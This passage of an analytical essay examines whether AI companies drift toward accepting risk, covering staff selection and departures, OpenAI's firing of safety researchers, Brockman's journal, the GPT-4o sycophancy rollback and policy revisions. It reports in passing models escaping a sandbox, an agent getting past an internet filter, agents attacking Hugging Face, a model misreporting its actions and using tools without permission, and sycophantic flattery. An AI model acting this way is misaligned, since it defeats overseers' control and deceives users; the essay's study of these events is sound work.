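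The term "deviance" raises a similar difficulty. The O-rings had a design standard, so anyone could see that erosion departed from it. AI developers often have no agreed standard for how a model should behave, and Barkett and colleagues warn that whatever companies usually do may simply become the standard. Drift would then be harder to detect and to prove.

Because the paper studies three famous disasters, it can show how the mechanisms work but not how often they end in failure. It also concedes that AI companies are more aware of the risks than NASA or Boeing were at a similar stage. Most importantly, it accepts that "consistency is not proof." Departing researchers and rewritten safety policies fit the theory that companies are drifting, but also the theory that they are learning under difficult conditions. The paper suggests a partial test, which is whether policies change in response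 to new safety findings or to competitors' moves.

Learning from a failure can look much like coming to accept it. After the model escaped its sandbox, OpenAI used the failure to develop new tests and closer monitoring, as a company that was learning should. But NASA's engineers also investigated each damaged booster, fixed what they thought was the cause and went back to flying. They erred by continuing without understanding the erosion well enough to know how much worse it could get. The equivalent questions for OpenAI are why this model looked for a way out when earlier ones had given up, and what a more capable model would do in the same position.

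## How hiring, departure and shared denial make belief uniform

NASA's engineers gradually came to accept damaged O-rings by studying them. But a company's staff can also come to agree without anyone changing their mind if people who doubt its strategy turn down its job offers or soon leave. Everyone who remains may be sincere, and none of them need have reasoned badly.

Noam Chomsky, the linguist and critic of the American press, made this point to the British journalist Andrew Marr in a 1996 BBC interview. Chomsky had argued that the news media keep debate within limits that suit powerful institutions. Marr asked how Chomsky could know that journalists like Marr were censoring themselves. Chomsky replied that he wasn't accusing Marr of self-censorship. He was sure Marr believed what he said, but thought Marr wouldn't have had his job if he had believed something else.

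The reply proves little by itself, because it applies to people in many jobs. A bishop who lost his faith might not stay a bishop for long, but that doesn't settle whether God exists. To explain why a group agrees, one has to show that people with other views are less likely to get or keep the job.

### One hundred employees

In 1987, the organizational psychologist Benjamin Schneider described how an organization's staff become more alike over time. In his attraction-selection-attrition model, people apply to organizations that seem to suit them, the organizations hire applicants who resemble the existing staff, and those who turn out not to fit leave. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, trace the model to Schneider's claim that the attributes of an organization's people fundamentally determine how it behaves.

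Suppose an AI company has 100 employees, and half of them doubt that its releases are safe. Each year 30% of the doubters leave, but only 10% of the believers. In the first year 15 doubters and 5 believers go, and the company hires 20 replacements. If half the recruits are doubters, the company starts its second year with 45 doubters. If worried people mostly don't apply, so that only a fifth of the recruits are doubters, it starts with 39. At the same rates every year, the number of doubters falls as follows:

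| After | Half of recruits are doubters | A fifth of recruits are doubters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 45 | 39 |
| 2 years | 41 | 31 |
| 3 years | 38 | 25 |
| 5 years | 33 | 17 |
| Long run | 25 | 8 |

Promotion can make the leadership more uniform than the staff. If the company with 17 doubters is twice as likely to promote a believer as a doubter, only about 9% of the people it promotes will be doubters.

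A survey of that company would show confidence rising from 50% to 83% in five years, even though the original hundred, including those who had left, were as divided as ever. An outsider who saw the survey might conclude that the people closest to the models had found them safe. An employee can make the same mistake if she is reassured that most of her colleagues agree with her, because they are there partly because they agree.

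The believers may still be right, and the doubters who left mistaken. Safety nonprofits and campaign groups also attract people who are already worried, so agreement among their staff should also count for less as evidence.

The evidence for Schneider's model is better on personality than on opinion. *Personality and organizations* (Schneider, Smith and colleagues) compared about 13,000 managers in 142 American organizations and found that managers in the same organization tended to have similar personalities. *The Attraction-Selection-Attrition Model of Organizational Behavior and the Homogeneity of Managerial Personality* (Denton, 1999) found that individual employees' personalities varied less as length of service increased. This could be because misfits leave or because people grow alike by working together. The evidence on how people choose employers is weaker. In *Do People Make the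 Place?*, participants chose between job offers from two organizations. The people who chose one organization differed from those who chose the other in their need for achievement, but not in any of the other needs measured.

Opinion may matter more at AI companies than personality did in these studies, because people who think building advanced AI is reckless are unlikely to apply.

### What people gave up to leave

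In late 2020 and early 2021, several OpenAI staff left and founded Anthropic. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat*, they wanted to build AI more carefully. Their leader, Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of research, later said that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive and that it was better to pursue your own with people you trust. The founders gave up senior jobs at a leading company for a start-up that might have failed, though their shares have since made them far richer than most people who stayed.

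Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because, he said, he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it neared AGI. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticize it, and said in its exit papers that those who refused could lose their vested equity. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose equity he estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth. After the terms became public, OpenAI dropped them and said it would not take back anyone's vested equity, so he kept his. Until then, employees who left because they doubted the company had a strong reason to keep quiet, and colleagues who stayed may not have heard why they left.

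Jan Leike resigned the next month. He and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who left the same week, had led the company's superalignment team, which worked on preventing long-term disaster from advanced AI. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get enough computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Axios reported in *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, replied that they didn't yet know when they would reach their safety bar for releases, and that it was fine if this delayed them. Leike gave up his post and his influence at OpenAI, but within weeks he was doing similar work at Anthropic.

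Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was "acting responsibly", according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still held shares in OpenAI. He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that pressure to race would make it cut corners.

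Giving up money is good evidence that a person means what he says. It doesn't show that he is right, or that those who stay are insincere. They may also be acting on their beliefs.

People also leave AI companies for reasons other than doubts about safety. Rivals make them very large offers, and many people in the industry change jobs every few years anyway. Some want to run their own company, or have lost an argument about resources. People who leave in protest also attract more attention than people who leave for better pay. Four famous departures are not enough to show that selection is making opinion uniform. That would require comparing how often doubters and believers leave the same company, and the companies don't publish those figures.

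The departures also suggest that selection can sort people between companies. Some of OpenAI's most worried staff moved to Anthropic, first Amodei's group and later Leike. In his resignation post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* carries in Turkish, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the risks to civilization. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the risks well, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to build the technology themselves.

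If Coxon is right, people can stay at Anthropic without thinking AI is safe, but they have to think that a dangerous race is a good reason to take part in it. Those who stop thinking so, as he did, may leave. He told Mills that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China could help justify pushing ahead. But people can share his fears and stay. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

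### Believing what the job requires

A job can also change the people who stay in it. The sociologist Robert Jackall interviewed managers at large American companies in the early 1980s for *Moral Mazes* (1988). He found that they were constantly uncertain about what would count as success and depended on their superiors' approval for almost everything. One former executive told him that what is right in a corporation is what the man above you wants from you.

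Jackall noticed that successful managers adapted quickly to changes in what their superiors wanted, and that many came to believe the positions they had to defend. Believing them helps a manager at work, since colleagues can usually tell when someone is defending a policy half-heartedly. It also spares the manager from feeling like a fraud. The debaters who moved towards their assigned side did something similar.

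Jackall also described an accountant, whom he called Brady, who didn't adapt. Brady found financial irregularities at his company and kept reporting them to more senior people until the company dismissed him. When Jackall discussed the case with other managers, many thought Brady had been foolish to persist. An outsider would probably consider him honest, but they thought he had broken the rules for getting along with his superiors.

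Jackall studied only a few companies, and people who are good at showing loyalty to their superiors may also be good at faking conviction for a sociologist. But his managers were often quite frank about expediency, which makes it less likely that they were all putting on an act for him. His account suggests how selection and motivated reasoning can work together. A company promotes people who can believe in its strategy, and their new positions give them more reason to believe in it.

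### When denial is contagious

Agreement could also spread because one person's refusal to face bad news makes it harder for the next person to face it. The economist Bénabou (2013) modeled this possibility mathematically in *Groupthink*. The people in his model suffer from dread of future harm as well as from the harm itself. They all see the same signals about how their shared project is going, but they can choose, not necessarily consciously, how to interpret and remember them.

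Denial spares people dread but stops them from protecting themselves. According to *Groupthink*, which effect matters more to someone depends on what other people's denial does to her. If colleagues who ignore a problem make its consequences worse for everyone, she has more to dread when she faces the truth, so she is more tempted to look away too. If she benefits from their delusions, she has less to dread and becomes more realistic.

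Consider an example with invented numbers, much simpler than Bénabou's model. An engineer sees signs that her company's project is in trouble. If she faces them, she suffers the eventual loss plus dread equal to half that loss. If she denies them, she feels no dread but loses an extra 3 because she took no precautions. Denial is therefore better for her whenever the expected loss, not counting the extra 3, is more than 6.

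| Situation | Cost of facing the truth | Cost of denial |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues face the problem and limit the loss to 4 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Colleagues deny it, the loss is 10, and she can't escape it | 10 + 5 = 15 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| Colleagues deny it, but by facing it she can sell out and lose only 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 10 + 3 = 13 |

When she can't escape the loss, she does best by doing what her colleagues do. A company full of realists and a company full of deniers can therefore both be stable, even with the same people and evidence. Each denier loses 13 instead of 6, but none of them can gain by facing the truth alone. In the last row, facing the truth protects her, so her colleagues' denial doesn't spread to her.

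An AI company whose staff hold shares they can't sell fits the second row. If colleagues ignore a serious fault, the shares lose value, and an employee who notices can only worry. Employees who can sell are closer to the last row, because they can profit from other people's optimism by selling before the bad news spreads. Anthropic's stock-market listing should weaken this financial pressure towards denial, at least once employees can sell. OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly, though the company has sometimes let staff sell some.

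Nobody can escape a catastrophe by selling their stake. An ordinary employee can also do little alone to prevent one, so she loses little by denying the risk. For both reasons, the model predicts that denial about catastrophic risk will spread easily.

But many employees don't deny this risk. In July 2026, more than a thousand staff of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, guessed that the signatories were 8–10% of all staff at these companies, according to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi. Her colleague Mikita Balesni wrote publicly that he thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans. Employees might find it easier to maintain a shared belief that their company's course is the best available than a belief that AI is harmless,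 since they can hold the first while admitting the danger.

Bénabou's model also implies that denial spreads downwards through a hierarchy. A junior engineer can lose her job and savings because of a chief executive's mistakes, while her own mistakes barely affect him, so she has more reason to adopt his view than he has to adopt hers. Jackall saw managers take their opinions from their superiors, though he attributed this to their dependence on approval. Bénabou's model shows that collective denial could arise among people who each do what is best for themselves, but not that it has arisen at any AI company.

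### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Wang, Balesni and their fellow safety researcher Tomek Korbak. The most detailed account is a *Wall Street Journal* report, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. A month before the dismissals, the news site The Information had reported on a technique that it said made GPT-6 Astra more powerful but revealed less of the model's thinking. OpenAI began looking for a leak. Its security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. A week later, managers dismissed the researchers in simultaneous meetings.

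OpenAI said it fired the employees for violating its policies on sensitive information, "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out." It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal but said this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

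The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside OpenAI and say the company never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks and investigated the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He said managers told him he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Greenblatt had helped METR with that investigation, and Balesni said OpenAI had authorized him to speak to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

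Wang's case is different. She said OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had once needed access for work, had asked the company to remove it, and had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the access itself wasn't the problem, so it is unclear what the problem was.

Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The timing makes this suspicion understandable, and in April 2024 OpenAI had already dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outsiders, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety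 Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

But the public evidence doesn't establish OpenAI's motive for the dismissals. The company had a commercial reason to look for whoever revealed a secret design, and employers sometimes have legal reasons not to publish what an investigation found. It had also hired Balesni and Korbak after they led a well-known paper on monitoring models' reasoning, and it had tolerated open criticism from them. Korbak once posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni wrote that part of him wished the dismissals were only "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". The Hans India quoted his post in *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

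The dismissals are better evidence of the risks of dissent. Researchers who worry about safety often need to talk to outside experts, so people investigating leaks are likely to look at them before colleagues who don't. Doubters may therefore lose their jobs more often even if no manager wants to punish doubt. Because OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the researchers did, their former colleagues can't easily tell which conversations are safe. Korbak said some had told him they were now afraid to raise concerns or talk to third parties. His report is secondhand and he has an interest in the dispute, but their fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI's account is true.

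Staff may all seem to agree because the doubters have left and those who remain believe what they say, or because doubters have stayed but are afraid to speak. A chief executive who hears no objections can't tell which is the case, and he may sincerely take the silence as support.

The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership on 8 October, asking it to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors and to set clear rules on how employees may work with them. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that on 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman to explain by 13 November what the researchers had shared and why it justified dismissal.

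Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from outside scrutiny, but OpenAI went ahead with the plan, announcing on 16 November that staff from four outside organizations would become "embedded assessors". One of them, Apollo Research, said that its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them without OpenAI's advance approval, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. For now, employees who haven't been approved can't discuss their doubts with Apollo's assessors without OpenAI knowing.

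## What the record shows at AI companies

Outsiders can't question an AI company's staff freely, so they have to work out what its leaders believe from other evidence. Four tests are useful:

1. Do private words match public ones? Someone who tells the public one thing and his diary another is probably lying to the public.
2. Does the company act on its stated belief when that is expensive? A cynic has little reason to pay for a belief he doesn't hold.
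3. What prompts the company to change its safety rules? A company that changes them in response to new findings about danger is probably learning. One that changes them when competitors move may be drifting.
4. Did the belief come before the interest? Money can't have caused a belief that someone held before there was money to be made from it.

Private notes and decisions that require sacrifice can expose someone who doesn't believe his own claims. They are less useful for detecting motivated reasoning, because a person who has talked himself into a convenient belief will put it in his private notes too, and may make real sacrifices for it. The history of a policy or belief is a better guide to bias.

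### Greg Brockman's journal

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued the company, accusing Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a money-making business without his knowledge. The trial ran from late April to 18 May 2026. The most striking evidence was Brockman's private journal, hundreds of pages long, which he had to give to Musk's lawyers. According to Mint's *The secret diary that Has spilled into the Musk vs. OpenAI feud*, Brockman testified that he wrote it for himself, and the judge quoted from it when she sent the case to trial. A private journal is good evidence of sincerity because it isn't written to deceive anyone else, though the writer may still be deceiving himself.

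The longest published entry dates from 6 November 2017. Brockman and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever doubted that donations could pay for the research they wanted, and would have preferred a "B-corp", a for-profit company with a public mission. Talks with Musk about forming one had collapsed that September because, OpenAI says, he demanded full control. Musk then wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit. Brockman wrote that they couldn't say they were committed, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie."

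Musk's lawyers presented this line as the worry of a man hiding his plans. OpenAI, which published longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), argues the opposite, that Brockman and Sutskever turned down Musk's terms because accepting them would have been deceptive. OpenAI's reading of this line is better, because someone prepared to lie has no need to avoid a statement on the grounds that it might turn out to be a lie.

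The rest of the entry is less flattering. Brockman drafted what they would tell Musk instead: that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. A few lines later he wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out." He also predicted that Musk would "correctly" say they hadn't been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit company, only without him. The drafted statement may have been true, but it left out what Musk would most have wanted to know, so it could have misled him as effectively as a lie.

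OpenAI says Musk knew the founders preferred a for-profit company. Even if so, this doesn't explain why Brockman expected a charge of dishonesty to be correct. OpenAI also points out that the founders considered removing Musk from the board and decided against it, partly because Sutskever thought it would be morally wrong. OpenAI and Musk's lawyers each had reasons to choose extracts that helped their side of the case.

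Both sides also quote a 2017 entry in which Brockman wrote that it would be wrong to "steal" the nonprofit from Musk by converting it without him, and called doing so "pretty morally bankrupt." The remark reads more naturally as a reason not to do this than as a confession. OpenAI did create a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, the year after Musk left. Brockman may have come to think that Musk's departure removed the objection, or he may have stopped worrying about it, and the 2017 entry can't show which.

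*What Will Take Me To $1B?* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Brockman asked himself the title's question in his journal days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Brockman testified that he never made Musk any such commitment, according to *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (Xu Yuan, 2026). His stake in OpenAI is now worth about $30 billion. Page Hedley, whom OpenAI hired in 2017 as its policy and ethics adviser, proposed a coalition of AI developers to avoid an arms race, and recalled that Brockman kept returning to the questions "How do we raise more money? How do we win?" Scott Alexander quotes Hedley's account, first published in The New Yorker, on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

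These passages show that Brockman had a strong financial interest and knew it, but not that he disbelieved in OpenAI's mission. A person can want a billion dollars and also think that only a well-funded company can develop AI safely, and the experiments on financial interest suggest that wanting the money would make that belief easier to hold. Musk's private remarks were no more high-minded. According to notes that OpenAI published, he said on a call that September that they had to work out how to move away from a plain nonprofit, and that it was "absolutely vital" to tell the story and "not lose moral high ground." Both people who mean well and people who are choosing a respectable reason care about keeping the moral high ground.

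The verdict settles none of this, because the jury never decided whether Altman and Brockman had breached a duty to the nonprofit's mission, as Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* points out. The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. Their finding was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal, complaining that the court had ruled only on "a calendar technicality", according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

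The journal entry is about OpenAI's legal structure, its funding and Musk's place in the company. Brockman wrote it fifteen months before OpenAI announced GPT-2, when the company had no language model to release or withhold. The entry is some evidence of how carefully he thought about honesty and how much he was willing to leave out, but it isn't evidence of whether he or anyone else at OpenAI believes that releasing models makes AI safer.

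Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified at the trial that Altman had once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, this was incorrect, and Murati answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth.

If Murati is right, this was a lie about a safety procedure, which is much closer to the question than anything in Brockman's journal. But it is one person's account of a private conversation, and she now runs a rival company. Altman could have misunderstood the lawyers. Even if he lied, he may have done so because he was confident the model was safe and thought the review was a waste of time. His belief about the model would then be sincere, but nobody could rely on him to have tested it.

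### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt off

Companies sometimes publish their own internal evidence. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions three days later and then restored the earlier version.

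OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the model's sycophancy to training that had "focused too much on short-term feedback." The programmer and blogger Simon Willison found this account thin. He was delighted with the much fuller review that followed on 2 May, which he compared to a good engineering report on a system failure (Willison, 2025).

That review, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes what the company knew before the launch. Its automated tests generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. But some of the experienced staff who try each model by hand had said that this one "felt" slightly off. They worried about its tone and style, though none of the testers explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing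 the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but models did not have to pass a test for it before release. OpenAI launched the update because users liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

There is little sign here that OpenAI said one thing in private and another in public. It had expected a subtle change and hadn't announced it, so it had made hardly any public claim that its private doubts could contradict. It wasn't indifferent either, since it ran several kinds of test. That leaves an error of judgment or motivated reasoning, which are hard to tell apart in this case even with inside evidence. One would have to know whether OpenAI would still have launched the model if the testers had loved it and the users hadn't. If not, it was consistently following the users, and that rule was at fault. If so, it was choosing whichever evidence favoured a launch.

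However, the rule itself favoured OpenAI's commercial interest. A good reaction from users is evidence both that a model is helpful and that they will keep using it. Flattery improves users' reactions but makes the model a worse adviser. The same problem arose in training, where the update rewarded the model partly for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes this helped weaken the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In most of the experiments on financial interest, people interpreted neutral evidence in a biased way. Here the measurement itself favoured the business, so even people who read the results fairly could have reached a biased conclusion.

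OpenAI also treated launching as the default, so the people with doubts had to make the case against it. The company says it asked itself whether to withhold the update, despite positive results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers." Barkett and colleagues warn against releasing a model in stages this way. They argue that developers who go on to the next stage unless somebody proves a failure repeat NASA's mistake of making those who urged caution prove the danger. They recommend that each step require positive evidence of safety, and that the authority to stop be independent of the authority to release. If OpenAI had asked whether it had good evidence that the model behaved well, the lack of any test for sycophancy would have counted against the launch.

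OpenAI concluded in its review that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems. Use did make this problem obvious, but OpenAI's own testers had sensed it before any customer saw the model, so the company could have learned the same thing by investigating their unease. The episode therefore supports iterative deployment less than OpenAI suggested.

The review is OpenAI's own account, and outsiders cannot check whether the testers' warnings were as mild as it says. Still, it admits that there were warnings, which a purely defensive company would have left out, since nobody would otherwise have known about the testers. OpenAI also promised to block launches over problems such as deception and unreliability even when users' reactions look good, and outsiders can check that promise against its later behaviour.

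### Pausing when it is expensive

OpenAI had a chance to keep that promise in September 2026. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but cancelled the release after internal tests. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* summarizes an interview that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave to The Wall Street Journal. Jain said the model misrepresented or obscured its actions more often than earlier models did, and used outside tools without asking permission. It had improved in other ways, such as being less inclined to avoid work. OpenAI confirmed the decision and gave no new release date, according to *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a report by the Romanian news agency Mediafax.

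OpenAI had already paused training twice. On 18 August, a month after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it announced that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run and said it was pausing other training of its most capable models. Two weeks before the second pause, Pachocki had promised that the company would withhold further scaling if necessary, and for a time at least it did.

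Such decisions cost money, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how much. During a pause in training, the company can still sell its existing models, but it loses whatever extra revenue the next model would have brought in. OpenAI's annualized revenue was close to $50 billion at the end of September. If a new model would have raised that by a tenth, which is only a guess, each month of delay cost about $400 million. OpenAI also cancelled the release at an awkward time, just before its annual developer conference and on the day Anthropic launched a new model.

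Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thinks the companies are calling for caution to win favour with investors before their stock-market listings. He told the Associated Press, in a report the Los Angeles Times ran as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, that large companies can present themselves as the safest bet and so build "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors. When the AP asked what OpenAI stood to gain, the company's spokeswoman cited the training pause, which unintentionally gave his theory some support.

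OpenAI also faced more immediate pressures. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from releasing new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. The Associated Press linked the September pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites, whereas OpenAI said in its own report that the agent's escape on 20 September had triggered the pause. A model that misreports what it has done is also a poor product, whatever one thinks about catastrophe, because businesses that give it access to their accounts or software will want to know what it did there.

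A sacrifice made in private, or before a scandal, is much stronger evidence of sincerity than one made under scrutiny, because outside pressure gives a cynical company reasons to make the same decision. As an invented example, suppose a sincere company would shelve a model with these test results nine times out of ten, and a cynical company facing a lawsuit and a Senate hearing would do so six times out of ten. The decision is then only one and a half times as likely from a sincere company, so someone who began with even odds should end up 60% confident of sincerity. If nobody had been watching and the cynical company would have shelved the model only one time in ten, the same decision would justify 90% confidence.

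OpenAI also gave up relatively little. It planned to keep the model's underlying design and train it further, and it had released GPT-6.2 by late November, so it lost only weeks. It had also talked to Anthropic and Google about a pause, and it would give up less by slowing down with them than by slowing down alone.

Even so, the decisions are hard to reconcile with the most cynical view, that OpenAI will release anything that sells. The company had a more capable model almost ready, a rival was launching that day, and investors wanted growth. It could have released the model with a warning, as it did with GPT-6 Astra, when it disclosed that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Instead, it withheld the model over the kind of behaviour it had promised in 2025 to treat as a reason to block a launch.

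The pauses are weaker evidence about motivated reasoning. Everyone could see that the model had failed its tests, and people rarely manage to believe a conclusion that the evidence so clearly contradicts. A biased company would err when the results were mixed, by finding reasons to pass a model that a disinterested reviewer would have held back. Those decisions lead to ordinary releases, so the public never hears about them.

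### What prompts a change of policy

The leading AI companies have written policies that describe when they will test a model, what safeguards it needs and when they will stop. They revise these policies often. Barkett and colleagues propose checking whether the revisions follow safety findings or competitors' moves. They predict that a company that is learning will refine or strengthen the capability levels that trigger extra precautions. If a company is drifting, they expect its language to become more permissive from one version to the next and its provisions for adjusting to competitors to become more firmly established.

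OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks in the world have changed, publicly admit the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. In the same revision, OpenAI set out more precisely which kinds of danger it tracks and how it judges safeguards. It also removed persuasion from the tracked categories, saying it would deal with that risk through its rules on how models behave and how people may use them.

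Anthropic went further in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Since 2023 it had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It also said that governments had been slow to act and that it was often unclear from testing whether a model had become dangerous. It replaced the pledge with a promise to publish safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks.

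Both revisions match the prediction for drift, because both companies made their own caution depend on what competitors do. But both also fit part of the prediction for learning. OpenAI made its categories more precise. Anthropic's point about testing came from trying to apply its earlier policy, and a company that finds it can't measure a threshold has a good reason to stop relying on it.

Barkett and colleagues' test also assumes that news about competitors is separate from news about safety. On the companies' argument, the two overlap, because if a rival has already released a model that can help people build a weapon, withholding a similar one prevents less harm than it would have before. This reasoning is fairly good for misuse, because a criminal needs only one supplier. It is much weaker for accidents, because if each company's agents might escape and do damage, a second reckless company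 adds its own risk to that of the first. A provision that treats all dangers alike therefore lets a company relax its safeguards more than the argument supports.

The provisions could also reinforce each other. If every developer may relax when another does, the least careful company can set the standard for all of them, even though each had a reasonable excuse at every step. OpenAI's condition that it must remain more protective than the offender slows this process but doesn't stop it, because another company can then cite OpenAI's new standard as its own excuse.

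The date of a policy revision is weak evidence of what prompted it. If rivals launch important models at random, twice a month on average, the chance that at least one launch falls in the 30 days before any given date is 1 − e⁻² ≈ 86%, so most revisions will seem to follow a competitor's move. Findings about danger also arrive constantly, so a company can nearly always cite one as its reason. Two revisions are far too few to separate these explanations. A researcher would have to compare many, and check whether companies tighten their rules after bad findings as readily as they loosen them after a rival's launch. Barkett and colleagues suggest coding the whole public history of these policies in this way and putting the testimony of former employees on the same timeline.

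OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their standards deliberately and publicly admitted that competition influenced them, unlike the engineers in Vaughan's account of NASA, who lowered their standard without noticing. That counts against cynical rationalization, since a cynic would have given a nobler reason than a rival's lead. But the companies may still have engaged in motivated reasoning. The argument that "stopping alone would make the world less safe" sounds sincere and may be correct, but it also conveniently allows the company to carry on. It also depends on the company's own judgment that it is one of the careful ones.

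A policy also matters less than what the company does under it. In September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on the day a competitor launched, the opposite of what one would expect from drift.

### Whether warnings of catastrophe are marketing

Leaders of AI companies have long said that their products could kill everyone. In September 2026 they said so more insistently and called for the industry to slow down. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, dismissed the calls as fearmongering from a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Trump called talk of such risks a "hoax" that helps China. Others suspected that the warnings were a sales technique.

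Scott Alexander replied to these suspicions in October on Astral Codex Ten and distinguished several versions. One is that companies call their AI dangerous to advertise it, because an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. Another is that talk of extinction distracts the public from existing harms. The most popular version is regulatory capture, in which the companies want rules that only a few large, well-connected firms could satisfy.

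The people the Associated Press interviewed make some of these charges more carefully. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said existential risk was again drawing attention away from other dangers, such as the military use of AI, which already kills people. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's AI testing centre, observed that the companies were promising to set their own terms for audits and choose the auditors, rather than asking for more oversight from the centre. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks the talk weakens political will that could otherwise lead to real restrictions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years.

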